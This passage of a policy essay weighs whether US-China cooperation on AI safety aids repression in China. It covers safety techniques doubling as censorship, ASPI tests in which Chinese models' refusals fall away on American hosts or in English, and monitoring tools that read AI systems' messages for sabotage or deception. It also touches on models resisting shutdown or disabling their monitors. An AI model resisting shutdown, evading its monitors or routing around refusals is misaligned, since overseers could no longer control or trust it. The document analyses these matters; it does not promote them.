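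These findings show that publicly funded Western scientists worked with institutions close to the police, but not that the police gained anything. A count of joint papers gives one on medical imaging the same weight as one on tracking people through a crowd. It also can't show which co-author supplied the useful idea, or whether the Chinese laboratory would have had it anyway. Police engineers can already read most published papers, so any extra help from co-authorship has to come from something else, such as training, unpublished data or advice on making a method work.

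The study's description of one of its own examples differs greatly from the research. The foundation presents AlphaTracker as a system capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". In *AlphaTracker*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe software they built for neuroscience, which follows several near-identical laboratory mice by their snouts, ears and tail bases. They expect that their method for grouping behaviours could work on humans with further training. But they adapted the tracking part from AlphaPose, an existing tool for following human bodies, so anyone who wanted to track people already had something more suitable. The paper's affiliations include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded SAIRI, and the similarly named Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but not SAIRI itself.

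A more troubling example is research by Carnegie Mellon University and Zhejiang Lab on tracking many objects at once, which has an obvious use in policing, whatever the researchers intended. Even there, the study concedes that the danger comes from the laboratories' ties to accused state bodies, not from how the scientists framed their projects.

Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Entanglements*, used a more selective method to study European research with China. They searched a large publication database for terms such as "biometrics" and "emotion recognition", then kept the papers whose Chinese co-authors worked for police bodies or for civilian institutions close to them. Passing both filters is much stronger evidence of a human rights risk than being on a list of 3,000. But to show that a paper contributed to repression, someone would still have to trace its method into a police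 contract, a patent or a working product.

Critics respond to the demand for tracing by pointing to Chinese security, intelligence and data laws, which oblige every organisation to share information with the state. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* argues that the police can therefore draw on any laboratory's work. This is a good reason not to rely on a Chinese partner's promise of confidentiality, but the police can have access to a great deal of research that is of no use to them.

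The British security service MI5 has since made a more direct accusation. On 30 September it warned that over 100 academics in Britain had worked on research, some of it about AI, paid for by the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said acted for China's state security service (AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, 2026). China rejected the alert as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). If MI5 is right, a security service was choosing which research to pay for, which suggests that it expected to use the results. That is stronger evidence of contribution than a shared byline. If the academics didn't know who the client was, that would affect their responsibility but not the size of their contribution.

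None of this research was AI safety in the sense that matters for the US-China talks. The named projects concern tracking, imaging and recognition, which officials don't need in order to discuss loss of control. The Chinese state can also get help from American AI without any cooperation. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had misused its Claude models. Such access doesn't excuse a scientist who helps the operators, but it makes it harder to claim that a safety dialogue gives them something they would otherwise lack.

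### Safety methods that also censor

The methods that stop a language model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers can remove material on a subject from the model's training data. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they rate highly. They can add filters that block forbidden questions and answers. They then test the model with questions meant to get past these safeguards. To censor a political subject, a developer can follow the same steps with different ratings and a different list of forbidden subjects.

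China's rules follow this procedure closely. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training text and blacklist the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026). Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to draw forbidden answers from a model.

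Everything depends on what counts as illegal or negative. The technical document refers to 29 types of risk set out in its appendices. They include things that most governments would want to keep out of a model, and also a group of political offences under the heading of violating "core socialist values". A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), list the main thresholds:

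- Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk.
- In a random test of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.
- It should refuse fewer than 5 percent of the questions it ought to answer.

An AI safety engineer working on biological weapons risks might set tests of this form. But the sample questions published with the standard include how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law. The test set classifies both as threats to socialist values.

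"AI safety" therefore has a political meaning in China that it lacks in most Western usage. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, according to a translator's note in CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information control, found that 10 of the 17 companies behind a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the standard. Western researchers had welcomed the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. One signatory, Zhipu, regularly sends people to international safety meetings. When China Media Project asked Zhipu's model a test question about Taiwan's democratisation, the answer was that no such process had taken place.

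Chinese talk of AI safety is more than a cover for censorship. A safety report from a think tank under the industry ministry discusses "alignment resistance", as AI Safety in China notes, and this is close to what worries Western researchers about loss of control. China Media Project itself thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. But helping a Chinese developer detect a model that resists shutdown differs from helping it "meet safety standards", because those standards require censorship.

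#### What the ASPI tests found

Ryan and colleagues tested how the political rules affect models that describe pictures. They showed four Chinese models 160 images on 12 sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet and protests in support of the Uyghurs, along with control images. For comparison, they showed the same images to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked for a short description of the image and an explanation of its likely meaning, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran every test three times.

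The most informative comparison involved the same model on different companies' servers. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive prompts on Alibaba's own international service. On an American host's servers, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. Zhipu's GLM refused most of the sensitive subjects on Zhipu's own service and almost none on an American one.

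| Qwen's host | Language | Share of sensitive prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | All three | Under 30% |
| American provider | English | 98% |
| American provider | Simplified Chinese | 80% |
| American provider | Traditional Chinese | 65% |

Much of the refusing therefore happened in filters around the model, which disappear when someone else runs it, though in Qwen's case some of it had been trained into the model. OpenAI similarly describes its own moderation as a combination of teaching the model and filtering what it produces. Alibaba's filters were also crude, blocking some control images of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations.

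Besides sometimes refusing to answer, the Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when describing Tiananmen, and some referred to order and unity. When prompted in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Baidu's Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but in Simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist "cults". The contrast with Western models was imperfect, since ChatGPT also used cautious language fairly often, and DeepSeek's thin answers may have reflected a weaker model as much as deliberate censorship.

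The Human Rights Foundation funded both this report and the study of joint papers, so the two aren't independent. But the evidence that Chinese developers use safety techniques to censor is strong. ASPI published the image sources and the models' answers, so others can check the results, and earlier tests of text found similar censorship.

The evidence that cooperation on safety improves the censorship is much weaker. Western researchers published reinforcement learning from human feedback years ago, and Chinese developers can read the papers. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a Chinese report, with an author affiliated to the Ministry of Public Security, that cites a European working paper on how users get round a model's restrictions, and that citation didn't require a dialogue.

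Cooperation could add advances that aren't yet public. The gaps in the ASPI results show how unreliable present methods are. Censorship has failed when a Chinese model will discuss a Uyghur protest in English on an American server. If joint research produced refusals that survived translation, clever wording and a change of host, it would be a real gain against people seeking biological weapons, but it would also help censors close those gaps. The effect could reach beyond China. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a chatbot built in Uganda on top of Qwen that echoed Beijing's views and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

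### Would checking compliance mean watching people?

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to confirm that each side was complying. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of this problem as it applies to rival governments. Its examples of verification include confirming where a data centre is and what chips it holds, how much computing power went into training a model, and whether a developer trained it on a given set of data. Inspectors might visit, officials might spot-check shipments of chips, or the chips might keep a record.

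These methods monitor machines, and a meter that records the computing power used in a training run does not record who attended a mosque. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms or refutes an existing claim, from investigation, which looks for something new. Police surveillance is nearly always investigation. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. A similar limit on AI inspections would help protect the public as well as state secrets.

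An agreement could help repression if it covers how people use AI. If two governments agreed to stop anyone from using a model to design a pathogen, companies would have to examine users' requests, keep records and identify those who persisted. Under TC260-003, Chinese companies already track repeat offenders, and a Chinese company could use a better tracking system against people who keep asking about Xinjiang. If the agreement also required companies to pass on names, it would involve monitoring people as well as chips.

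Labels on AI-generated content raise a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues list watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin among the possible topics for joint work, and Chinese rules already require visible labels and hidden data. A label that shows only that a machine made a picture does little harm, but one that identifies the account behind it would help the police find people who mock Xi Jinping.

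The safety tools most likely to help repression are those that monitor AI systems while they work. As developers let models act on their own, they use other software to read the models' messages and look for signs of sabotage or deception. Such software can also search people's messages for hidden intentions. After reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that AI now does much of the censorship work in China but still depends on people for cultural and political judgement. Engineers have compared the hunt for new euphemisms to a game of Whac-a-Mole. Software that was good at detecting an AI's concealed plans might supply some of the judgement that censors' AI lacks, for example by recognising dissidents' veiled jokes.

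This danger is plausible, but nobody has documented a case in which police obtained an AI oversight tool through safety cooperation. The worry about chip inspections is weaker still, since even a misused inspection would mostly reveal information about equipment.

### Which activities carry the most risk?

Bucknall and colleagues compared cooperation on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they asked whether it might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to cause harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. They judged verification and protocols less difficult areas than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rule out the latter two. These four risks almost entirely concern the security of states, so a project could avoid all of them and still help the police in Xinjiang.

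The table below ranks activities by how much they could help repression. The ranking is a judgement based on what each activity would give an abusive government, because nobody has measured the effects. The last column gives Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion about security for the most similar area they considered.

| Activity | Risk of helping repression | What could be misused | Security verdict on the nearest area |
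|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of monitoring tools | High | Working software for reading messages or tracking users | More difficult (infrastructure) |
| Joint model research | Medium, high for some subjects | Stronger refusals, better recognition, practical know-how | No single verdict |
| Joint evaluations | Low to medium | Tests of political content or minority languages | More difficult (evaluations) |
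| Shared lists of dangerous behaviours | Low | Political offences added to the list | Less difficult (protocols) |
| Incident hotlines | Very low | Names of individuals in a report | Less difficult (protocols) |

Monitoring tools are the greatest concern because they need the least adaptation. Police would have to do a lot of engineering to apply a research paper, whereas finished software may need only new instructions. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly testing systems for supervising AI avoids many of the risks of testing the models themselves. That may be right for military secrets, but the risk of repression depends heavily on whether the partners exchange test results or the software.

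It is hard to say how much joint model research could help repression, because the term covers so much. Work on making models refuse requests reliably is very useful to a censor, while work on why a model resists being switched off is of little use. Some safety research also improves models generally, as Bucknall and colleagues observe of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that makes them more useful for police work too. Who the partner is matters less than critics sometimes suggest if both sides publish everything, and more if the work involves months of close technical help.

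Joint evaluations that pose less risk to security can pose more risk to human rights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid revealing secrets by testing models for false or biased content instead of skill at cyberattacks. That would be safer for intelligence agencies but may be worse for Chinese dissidents, because Chinese regulators enforce the party's version of events when they police false information and bias. A joint test of whether a model will help make a pathogen would be more sensitive for the two governments but of little use to a censor.

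Bucknall and colleagues see particular value in testing models in many languages with partners who know them, but this raises the same difficulty. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor what people say, because commercial models are not good enough. A shared set of Uyghur test questions and graded answers, even if well meant, could help make models good enough for this monitoring.

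A shared list of dangerous behaviours would transfer little technology, but its wording could be a risk. China's framework for AI safety includes threats to "social stability" and "ideological safety", according to Wong and Fedasiuk, and Chinese negotiators could ask for something similar. A list of specific conduct by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission or disabling their monitors, would leave much less room for such terms. A vaguer entry such as "harmful content" would let each government decide what it covers.

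An incident hotline gives the police almost no useful information as long as its messages describe what an AI system did. But some incidents are caused by people, and if an American official reported that a named Uyghur exile had misused a model, the warning could endanger the exile's relatives. If the messages leave out names, a hotline gives almost no material help to repression, and an objector would have to argue that it legitimates the Chinese government or discourages other governments from criticizing it.

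## Does cooperation strengthen a regime or excuse its abuses?

Even if cooperation gives the Chinese police nothing they can use, it might make the government look more legitimate or make people more willing to overlook its abuses. There is fairly good evidence that a public meeting with an American president helps a leader keep power, but very little evidence that technical contact between officials does. Psychologists have studied whether good deeds excuse bad ones for 25 years, and the effect looks smaller now than it did at first.

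### Who speaks for China?

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Yaqiu Wang cites these figures in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) and cautions against taking Chinese enthusiasm at face value. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles that said AI will lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national cyber identification system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Wang grants that people in China can complain publicly about scams or lost jobs, but the government has crushed most of the independent groups that could turn complaints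 into pressure.

Wang calls some cooperation "not only desirable but necessary". But she worries about negotiators who mistake Beijing's stated priorities for the full range of concerns in China, which she thinks "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". A week later, on 2 July, the Human Rights Foundation (2026) drew on her article in a statement urging "clear-eyed caution" about US-China cooperation on AI. It said that seeking guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression.

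This charge of complicity is unusual because the alleged help is treating a censor's summary of public opinion as complete. Suppose the two governments publish a joint list of AI risks. Chinese officials propose loss of control and online fraud, and nobody proposes facial recognition on the Beijing subway, which Lao criticised in 2019. The list then makes her concern look like a foreign one.

A defender of the talks can reply that governments always speak for their citizens in negotiations, and that nobody takes a Chinese position paper as evidence of what Chinese citizens think. This reply works well for AI accidents, since Lao and the ministry she criticises would presumably both like to avoid a catastrophe, but badly for any risk that the Chinese state itself poses to people in China. Wang presents the reinforcement as a danger, and neither she nor the foundation offers evidence that it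 has happened.

### Meetings between leaders

Malis and Smith (2021), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, asked why leaders travel so much when their officials could settle most business by phone. In their explanation, someone thinking of joining a coup or a protest movement doesn't know how secure the leader is and will suffer if the attempt fails. An American president has large intelligence services and little spare time, and gains nothing from a deal with a leader who falls before delivering his side of it. If the president meets the leader, the potential challenger can therefore infer that Washington expects the leader to last, and becomes less likely to act.

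They tested this theory on presidential visits between 1960 and 2013, using records of 1,156 leaders over 6,023 leader-years (a leader-year is one leader's time in office during one year). Leaders who met the president, in their own country or in the United States, had a 51 to 70 percent lower risk of losing office. The analysis controlled for economic growth, the leader's age, protests, trade, aid, alliances and other factors that might explain both the visit and the leader's survival.

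The data confirm that presidents prefer to meet leaders who look secure, but Malis and Smith argue that the visits themselves also help leaders stay in office. The link between visits and staying in office was stronger in countries with recent strikes, protests, riots or purges, where a leader's future is hard to predict. It was also stronger for coups and other irregular removals. Their coefficients imply about an 80 percent lower risk of irregular removal, against 58 to 69 percent for regular removal, although the data contained only 182 irregular cases. If presidents were only choosing leaders who were already secure, one would expect a weaker link in both situations.

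The theory makes deterrence hard to separate from good forecasting. A visit deters a leader's opponents only if the president knows something they don't, and a president with that knowledge would tend to visit leaders who would survive even if everyone ignored the visit. So the 51 to 70 percent probably reflects some of both.

Malis and Smith also found that visits made the most difference to leaders whom the United States criticised most in its human rights reports. They reason that a president would rather avoid such a leader, so the leader's opponents learn more from a visit. This finding is highly relevant to the complicity objection to summits.

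The theory has much less bearing on a working-level dialogue. The signal is believable because a president spends scarce time in public on a particular leader. A video call between technical staff takes little effort from Washington, and a Chinese dissident would learn nothing from it about Xi Jinping's hold on power. The theory suggests that even Xi's own meetings with Trump have a small effect, because visits are most informative when they are least expected, and any American president has to deal with China's leader. They also had trade and Taiwan to discuss in 2026, and would surely have met without AI on the agenda. If AI cooperation were the reason for holding an extra summit, it would deserve some of the blame for that summit's effects.

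Keeping office is also different from persecuting people. Malis and Smith measured how long leaders lasted, not how many people they detained.

### Repression around the 1978 World Cup

Better evidence on repression itself comes from Argentina, whose military government hosted the football World Cup in 1978. In *International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies*, Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards (2022) compiled detailed data on where and when the government's forces attacked people, then compared it with where and when foreign journalists were present.

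Argentina's government wanted the publicity but feared what reporters might see, a problem that the Hertie School's *The repression behind international sporting events* calls the "scrutiny-publicity dilemma". The government responded by changing when it used repression. Before the tournament it cleared the streets, especially around the hotels reserved for foreign journalists, and increasingly did so covertly. During the tournament it largely held back, and the remaining violence varied with the journalists' working shifts. Afterwards, violence rose again in the places where the journalists had been.

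These results suggest that foreign attention doesn't reliably protect people. It restrained the government for a few weeks, but people whom the police might have left alone in a normal year disappeared because visitors were coming. The University of Copenhagen (2022) goes further, saying that international sporting events often set off waves of repression in autocracies. The paper's detailed data come from one tournament under one unusually violent government, so they can't show how often such events lead to repression.

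Little of this applies to a dialogue on AI safety. A meeting of a dozen officials does not attract a foreign press corps, and the police have no reason to clear the surrounding streets. A large international AI conference in a Chinese city would be a closer parallel, and its organisers could reasonably worry about what the police did to local activists in the weeks before it.

### What foreign audiences think

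Legitimation can also happen abroad, if cooperation makes foreigners think better of a government. Leaders do gain popularity by travelling. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush studied 86 high-level visits between 2008 and 2018 by 15 leaders from nine countries, including China. As Dartmouth's *Public Diplomacy Can Shape Foreign Public Opinion* (2021) explains, they used Gallup polls to compare opinion of the visiting leader just before and just after each visit. Approval rose in the host country and stayed higher for weeks, according to Political Science Now's *Can a Single Visit from a Foreign Leader Sway Domestic Public Opinion?*

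Publicity doesn't always make a government more popular. Gläßel, Scharpf and Edwards surveyed over 2,000 Germans just before and just after the opening of the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, finishing before Germany's first match so that the result couldn't affect the answers. They report in *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, that opinions of Qatar barely changed. Germans thought no better of its treatment of workers or gay people, though they became more positive about the situation of women. They also became warmer towards the Arab world in general, more critical of German media and more opposed to boycotts of autocratic hosts. If these shifts are real, the government gained mainly because its critics lost credibility. But the survey asked so many questions that a few of the changes may be due to chance.

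The experiments closest to the worry about AI safety tested how people judge an authoritarian government that does something useful. Calvert Jones, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, asked Americans about imaginary Middle Eastern countries without democracy or a free press. In the first of three experiments, with 3,378 respondents, a country with no reforms under way scored 34.7 out of 100 for favourability. Mentioning a reform, such as better education or action on climate change, raised the score by almost 10 points on average.

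In the second experiment, reform raised favourability and support for trade by about 0.25 points on seven-point scales, and reduced support for boycotts and for cutting diplomatic ties by about 0.11 points. The third experiment included contributions to the wider world, such as advancing science and technology. According to the University of Maryland, domestic reforms generally improved a regime's image more than these contributions did, and women's rights had a particularly strong effect.

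Even a repressive government can improve its standing by helping with a global problem, but the gain in the second experiment was small. It was smaller still when the description added that observers doubted the reform because of the country's human rights record. This addition weakened the protection against boycotts and broken ties more than it weakened general goodwill, which is a good reason for rights groups to keep bringing up the record.

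Jones tested a government's own programmes, not joint work with Washington. An American president's decision to work with Beijing might have a larger effect than a reform that Beijing announces. But a working-level channel would reach far fewer people than the experiments did, because most Americans will never hear of it.

### Does contact with experts legitimate a government?

Nobody seems to have measured how dialogue on scientific safety affects a government's standing or its treatment of critics. The closest research concerns experts hired by authoritarian rulers. In *Adviser to the King*, Jones studied advisers from leading universities and consulting firms who work for the ruling elites of the Gulf monarchies. Fieldwork and three experiments cast doubt on whether these advisers make government more rational and whether they lend it some of their prestige.

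The survey experiments on reform gave a similar result. Telling respondents that technical experts had helped with a reform made little difference, although in one experiment Americans thought somewhat better of regimes whose experts were American. These results are modestly reassuring for a scientist who worries that her presence makes Beijing look respectable. The experts worked for the rulers on the rulers' own projects, so if they added little legitimacy, a foreign official who represents her own government in talks would probably add even less. But a few experiments on other countries can't rule out a small effect, and the exception involved American experts, the nationality at issue here.

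### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the tendency to permit or excuse bad conduct because of earlier good conduct, whether one's own or someone else's. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the best-known demonstration in 2001. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes how participants first chose one of five candidates for a consulting job. For some participants, the best-qualified candidate was African-American, and nearly all of them chose him. The others saw five white candidates, so they had no chance to show a lack of prejudice.

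All participants then imagined being the police chief of a small town where white officers were hostile to black colleagues. Those who had earlier picked the African-American candidate were more likely to say that a vacancy on the force suited a white person better. Monin and Miller got similar results for sexism. People who had rejected blatantly sexist statements, or picked a woman for the consulting job, were more likely to say that a stereotypically masculine job suited men better.

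Merritt and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In the first, good deeds earn *moral credits*, like deposits in a bank account. Someone who draws on these credits knows she is doing something wrong but feels entitled to do it. The credits are limited, and she should feel worse about herself after using them. In the second, good deeds provide *moral credentials*, proof of good character that changes how an ambiguous act looks. A manager with a record of promoting black staff can dismiss a black employee and feel sure that the reason was incompetence. Credentials don't run out, but they work only for acts that could have an innocent explanation.

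The credit and credential explanations predict different excuses for the detentions in Xinjiang. A foreign observer who gave Beijing credits for its work on AI safety would still call the detentions wrong, but would think China had done enough good to deserve some leniency. An observer who saw the same work as a credential might start to believe that the camps really were training centres. The second excuse would be more useful to the Chinese government, because it matches the government's own account of the camps.

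### When do observers excuse someone else?

Most licensing experiments test whether people excuse themselves, but Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, tested whether they excuse others. In a pilot study, learning of someone's good deeds made participants more forgiving of that person's later transgressions. In the first main study, good deeds earned leniency for a blatant wrong only if they were in a different area of life. Participants were somewhat lenient toward a man who committed sexual harassment if he had fought drug use among adolescents, but not if he had campaigned against sexual harassment, because he then seemed hypocritical.

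In the next study, Effron and Monin found that observers also excused ambiguous wrongs, such as possible harassment, whether or not the good deed was in the same area as the wrong. But only a good deed in the same area changed what observers thought the person had done, which fits the idea of credentials. Leniency for an unrelated good deed looks more like credit.

Work on AI safety should therefore do little to excuse blatant abuse of AI. A government that promises responsible AI and uses facial recognition to track Uyghurs invites the charge of hypocrisy. But observers could treat arbitrary detention as unrelated to AI and be somewhat lenient about it. China's critics may have noticed this already, since they often describe the camps and the surveillance systems together. It is unknown whether foreigners judge a state the way these participants judged an individual.

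### How large is the effect?

Researchers usually measure moral licensing as the gap between the licensed group and a control group in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a gap of 0.31. At that size, someone who had recently done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if licensing had no effect.

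Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back disappointing results. In 2019 Kuper and Bott tried to correct for this in two ways. The first method uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave −0.05, or no licensing. The second estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result isn't statistically significant, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

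Ferguson and colleagues (2024) examined 217 effect sizes from studies of what people do after a good deed, with 31,242 participants. Licensing, in which doing a good deed leads people to behave worse afterwards, was reliable only when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and not when they measured whether people did less good. The average effect size in licensing studies was about 0.11.

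#### New replications

Replications avoid the problem of missing studies, because researchers can commit to reporting whatever they find. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 Americans recruited online. The effect was between 0.02 and 0.08 for ethnicity. It was strongly reversed for gender, with participants who had first had a chance to hire from a disadvantaged group then expressing less preference for men. An earlier collaboration, Many Labs 3, had replicated Monin and Miller's result, though with a smaller effect.

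Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated studies drawn at random from the literature, so they could not pick easy targets. They preregistered their plans and used samples two and a half times the original size. Of the 25 replicated findings, 8 percent showed licensing, 20 percent showed the opposite, in which one good act leads to another, and 72 percent showed neither. Of the original results, 73 percent had shown licensing. The original studies were also far too small. Half had at most an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size the replications found.

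Both of the 2024 projects took place online, which may have affected their results. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, compared people who were observed by others with people who were not. Before correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.65 among observed participants and 0.13 among unobserved ones. After correction, it was 0.51 and about zero. On this view, people license themselves to protect their reputation rather than to feel good in private, so an anonymous online survey would be poorly suited to detecting the effect.

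| Analysis | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, 91 studies | 0.31 | – |
| Kuper and Bott, two methods | – | −0.05 and 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, licensing studies | 0.11 | – |
| *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 | not needed |
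| Xiao and colleagues, gender | −0.50 to −0.38 | not needed |

The reputational explanation is plausible, and the researchers predicted the difference in advance, but it rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. The corrected estimate for observed participants is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from zero to 0.79. Critics of AI cooperation can fairly cite moral licensing as a possible effect, particularly since diplomats and governments act in front of an audience, but not as an established one.

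### Three possible licences

Critics of cooperation can have three different people in mind when they talk about a licence, and the evidence differs for each.

#### Participants excuse their own silence

A Western scientist who has spent two years building an incident channel with Chinese colleagues might decline to sign a letter about detained Uyghur academics because she feels she has already done her share for humanity. This is the kind of self-licensing that psychologists have tested most, but they haven't tested it on scientists or diplomats who deal with persecuting governments.

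The general findings give only weak grounds for expecting licensing here, because the scientist's silence is a failure to do good, and Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only for bad acts. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, concluded that people tend to stay consistent when they connect a good act with their values in the abstract, but are more likely to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. The scientist may therefore speak up if she sees the channel as part of a commitment to protecting people, and keep quiet if she sees it as a completed job. She could also stay silent for a simpler reason, such as fear of losing her visa or the project, and an observer would have trouble telling this apart from licensing.

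#### The public excuses the regime

This form of licensing has the best evidence, though much of it comes from political scientists who don't call it licensing. Jones's respondents were slightly less willing to punish an authoritarian government that was carrying out reforms. Effron and Monin found that people were similarly lenient towards individuals. Neither study tested a joint AI project, and Jones's measures don't show whether respondents thought the abuses were less serious or merely wanted to encourage the reforms.

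Officials may also excuse a regime's abuses because of its good policies. *Gender Quotas and International Reputation* (Bush and Zetterberg 2020) quotes a scholar of Rwanda who wrote in 2008 that the ruling party's policies for women gave diplomats in Kigali "liberty to overlook the regime's authoritarianism and human rights abuses". But the diplomats may have wanted to overlook the abuses anyway and found a respectable reason in the policies. That would weaken the claim that the policies caused the indulgence, though it would hardly matter to the victims.

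#### The regime excuses itself

Chinese leaders might feel that their work on a global danger entitles them to do as they like in Xinjiang. No experiment has tested this on a government, and it isn't clear how one could. Nearly all the licensing experiments concern individuals. A few come closer to studying organisations, such as one in Donnelly and colleagues' sample that asked about a company's progress on ethical initiatives, but the participants were judging the company rather than running it.

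A state also has no single conscience that weighs good against bad, since the diplomats who negotiate an AI channel and the police who run a detention centre are different people with different superiors. Licensing could still pass from one group to the other. Donnelly and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment in which a close friend's choice of a minority candidate was enough to license participants' own prejudice. A policeman might conceivably feel licensed in the same way by his country's good works abroad.

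The idea that cooperation makes a government feel entitled to commit abuses deserves little weight. The Chinese government was already detaining people on a large scale in 2017, well before its AI talks with Washington, and it justified the detention centres as necessary to fight extremism. The Argentine government also seems to have acted more from calculation than entitlement in 1978, since it adjusted its violence to the movements of reporters. Cooperation would matter to such a government because it changed the consequences of being caught.

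### Can contact create openings?

Supporters of engagement reply that only people who meet Chinese officials can raise abuses with them. There is evidence that governments make concessions in return for public contact. Malis and Smith found that, after a presidential visit, a leader's country voted more closely with the United States at the UN. Its imports from the United States were also about 6 percent higher in the year after the president went there and about 3 percent higher after the leader came to the United States. Their later paper, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2024), describes such concessions as frequent.

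In 2011 Gabon cast a crucial vote for the Security Council resolution that authorised intervention in Libya. President Ali Bongo Ondimba then received an invitation to the White House, where he called for Muammar Gaddafi to step down. Washington got the support it wanted on Libya, but it wasn't seeking better treatment of people in Gabon. A US president who asks a government for votes or exports has less left to offer in exchange for better treatment of prisoners.

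China has made concessions on individual prisoners. It released the dissident Wei Jingsheng in November 1997, about two weeks after President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington, and Wang Dan in April 1998, two months before President Bill Clinton went to Beijing. Both men had to leave the country, and the laws that had put them in prison remained. Still, the timing strongly suggests that the visits helped free them.

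Publicity gives contact with a regime both its bargaining value and its power to legitimate. If a technical channel is too obscure to make Beijing look respectable, Beijing probably won't concede much to keep it. Defenders of low-level cooperation can therefore claim that it does little to strengthen the regime, or that it provides useful leverage, but they will struggle to defend strong versions of both claims. A summit provides more leverage, but it also does more to legitimate the regime.

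Officials in a quiet channel can still ask about abuses. An American delegate could raise the treatment of someone like Lao Dongyan as part of a discussion of AI governance. The delegate might ask why the authorities suspended a law professor's account for criticising a surveillance system, and whether Chinese researchers can report a dangerous AI model without being punished in the same way. Beijing would have a practical reason to take the second question seriously, because a government that punishes people for reporting bad news may learn of an AI accident too late.

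## Do extinction-scale stakes outweigh complicity?

A consequentialist can admit that AI talks help the Chinese police a little, or make Beijing look slightly more respectable, and still support the talks. If they have a real chance of preventing human extinction, that chance may far outweigh the harm they do. But permanent despotism could be a catastrophe of similar size, and cooperation might make it more likely.

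### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at any one time. If each of them lives for about 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Extinction would prevent all of them. Lowering its probability by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation:

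10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

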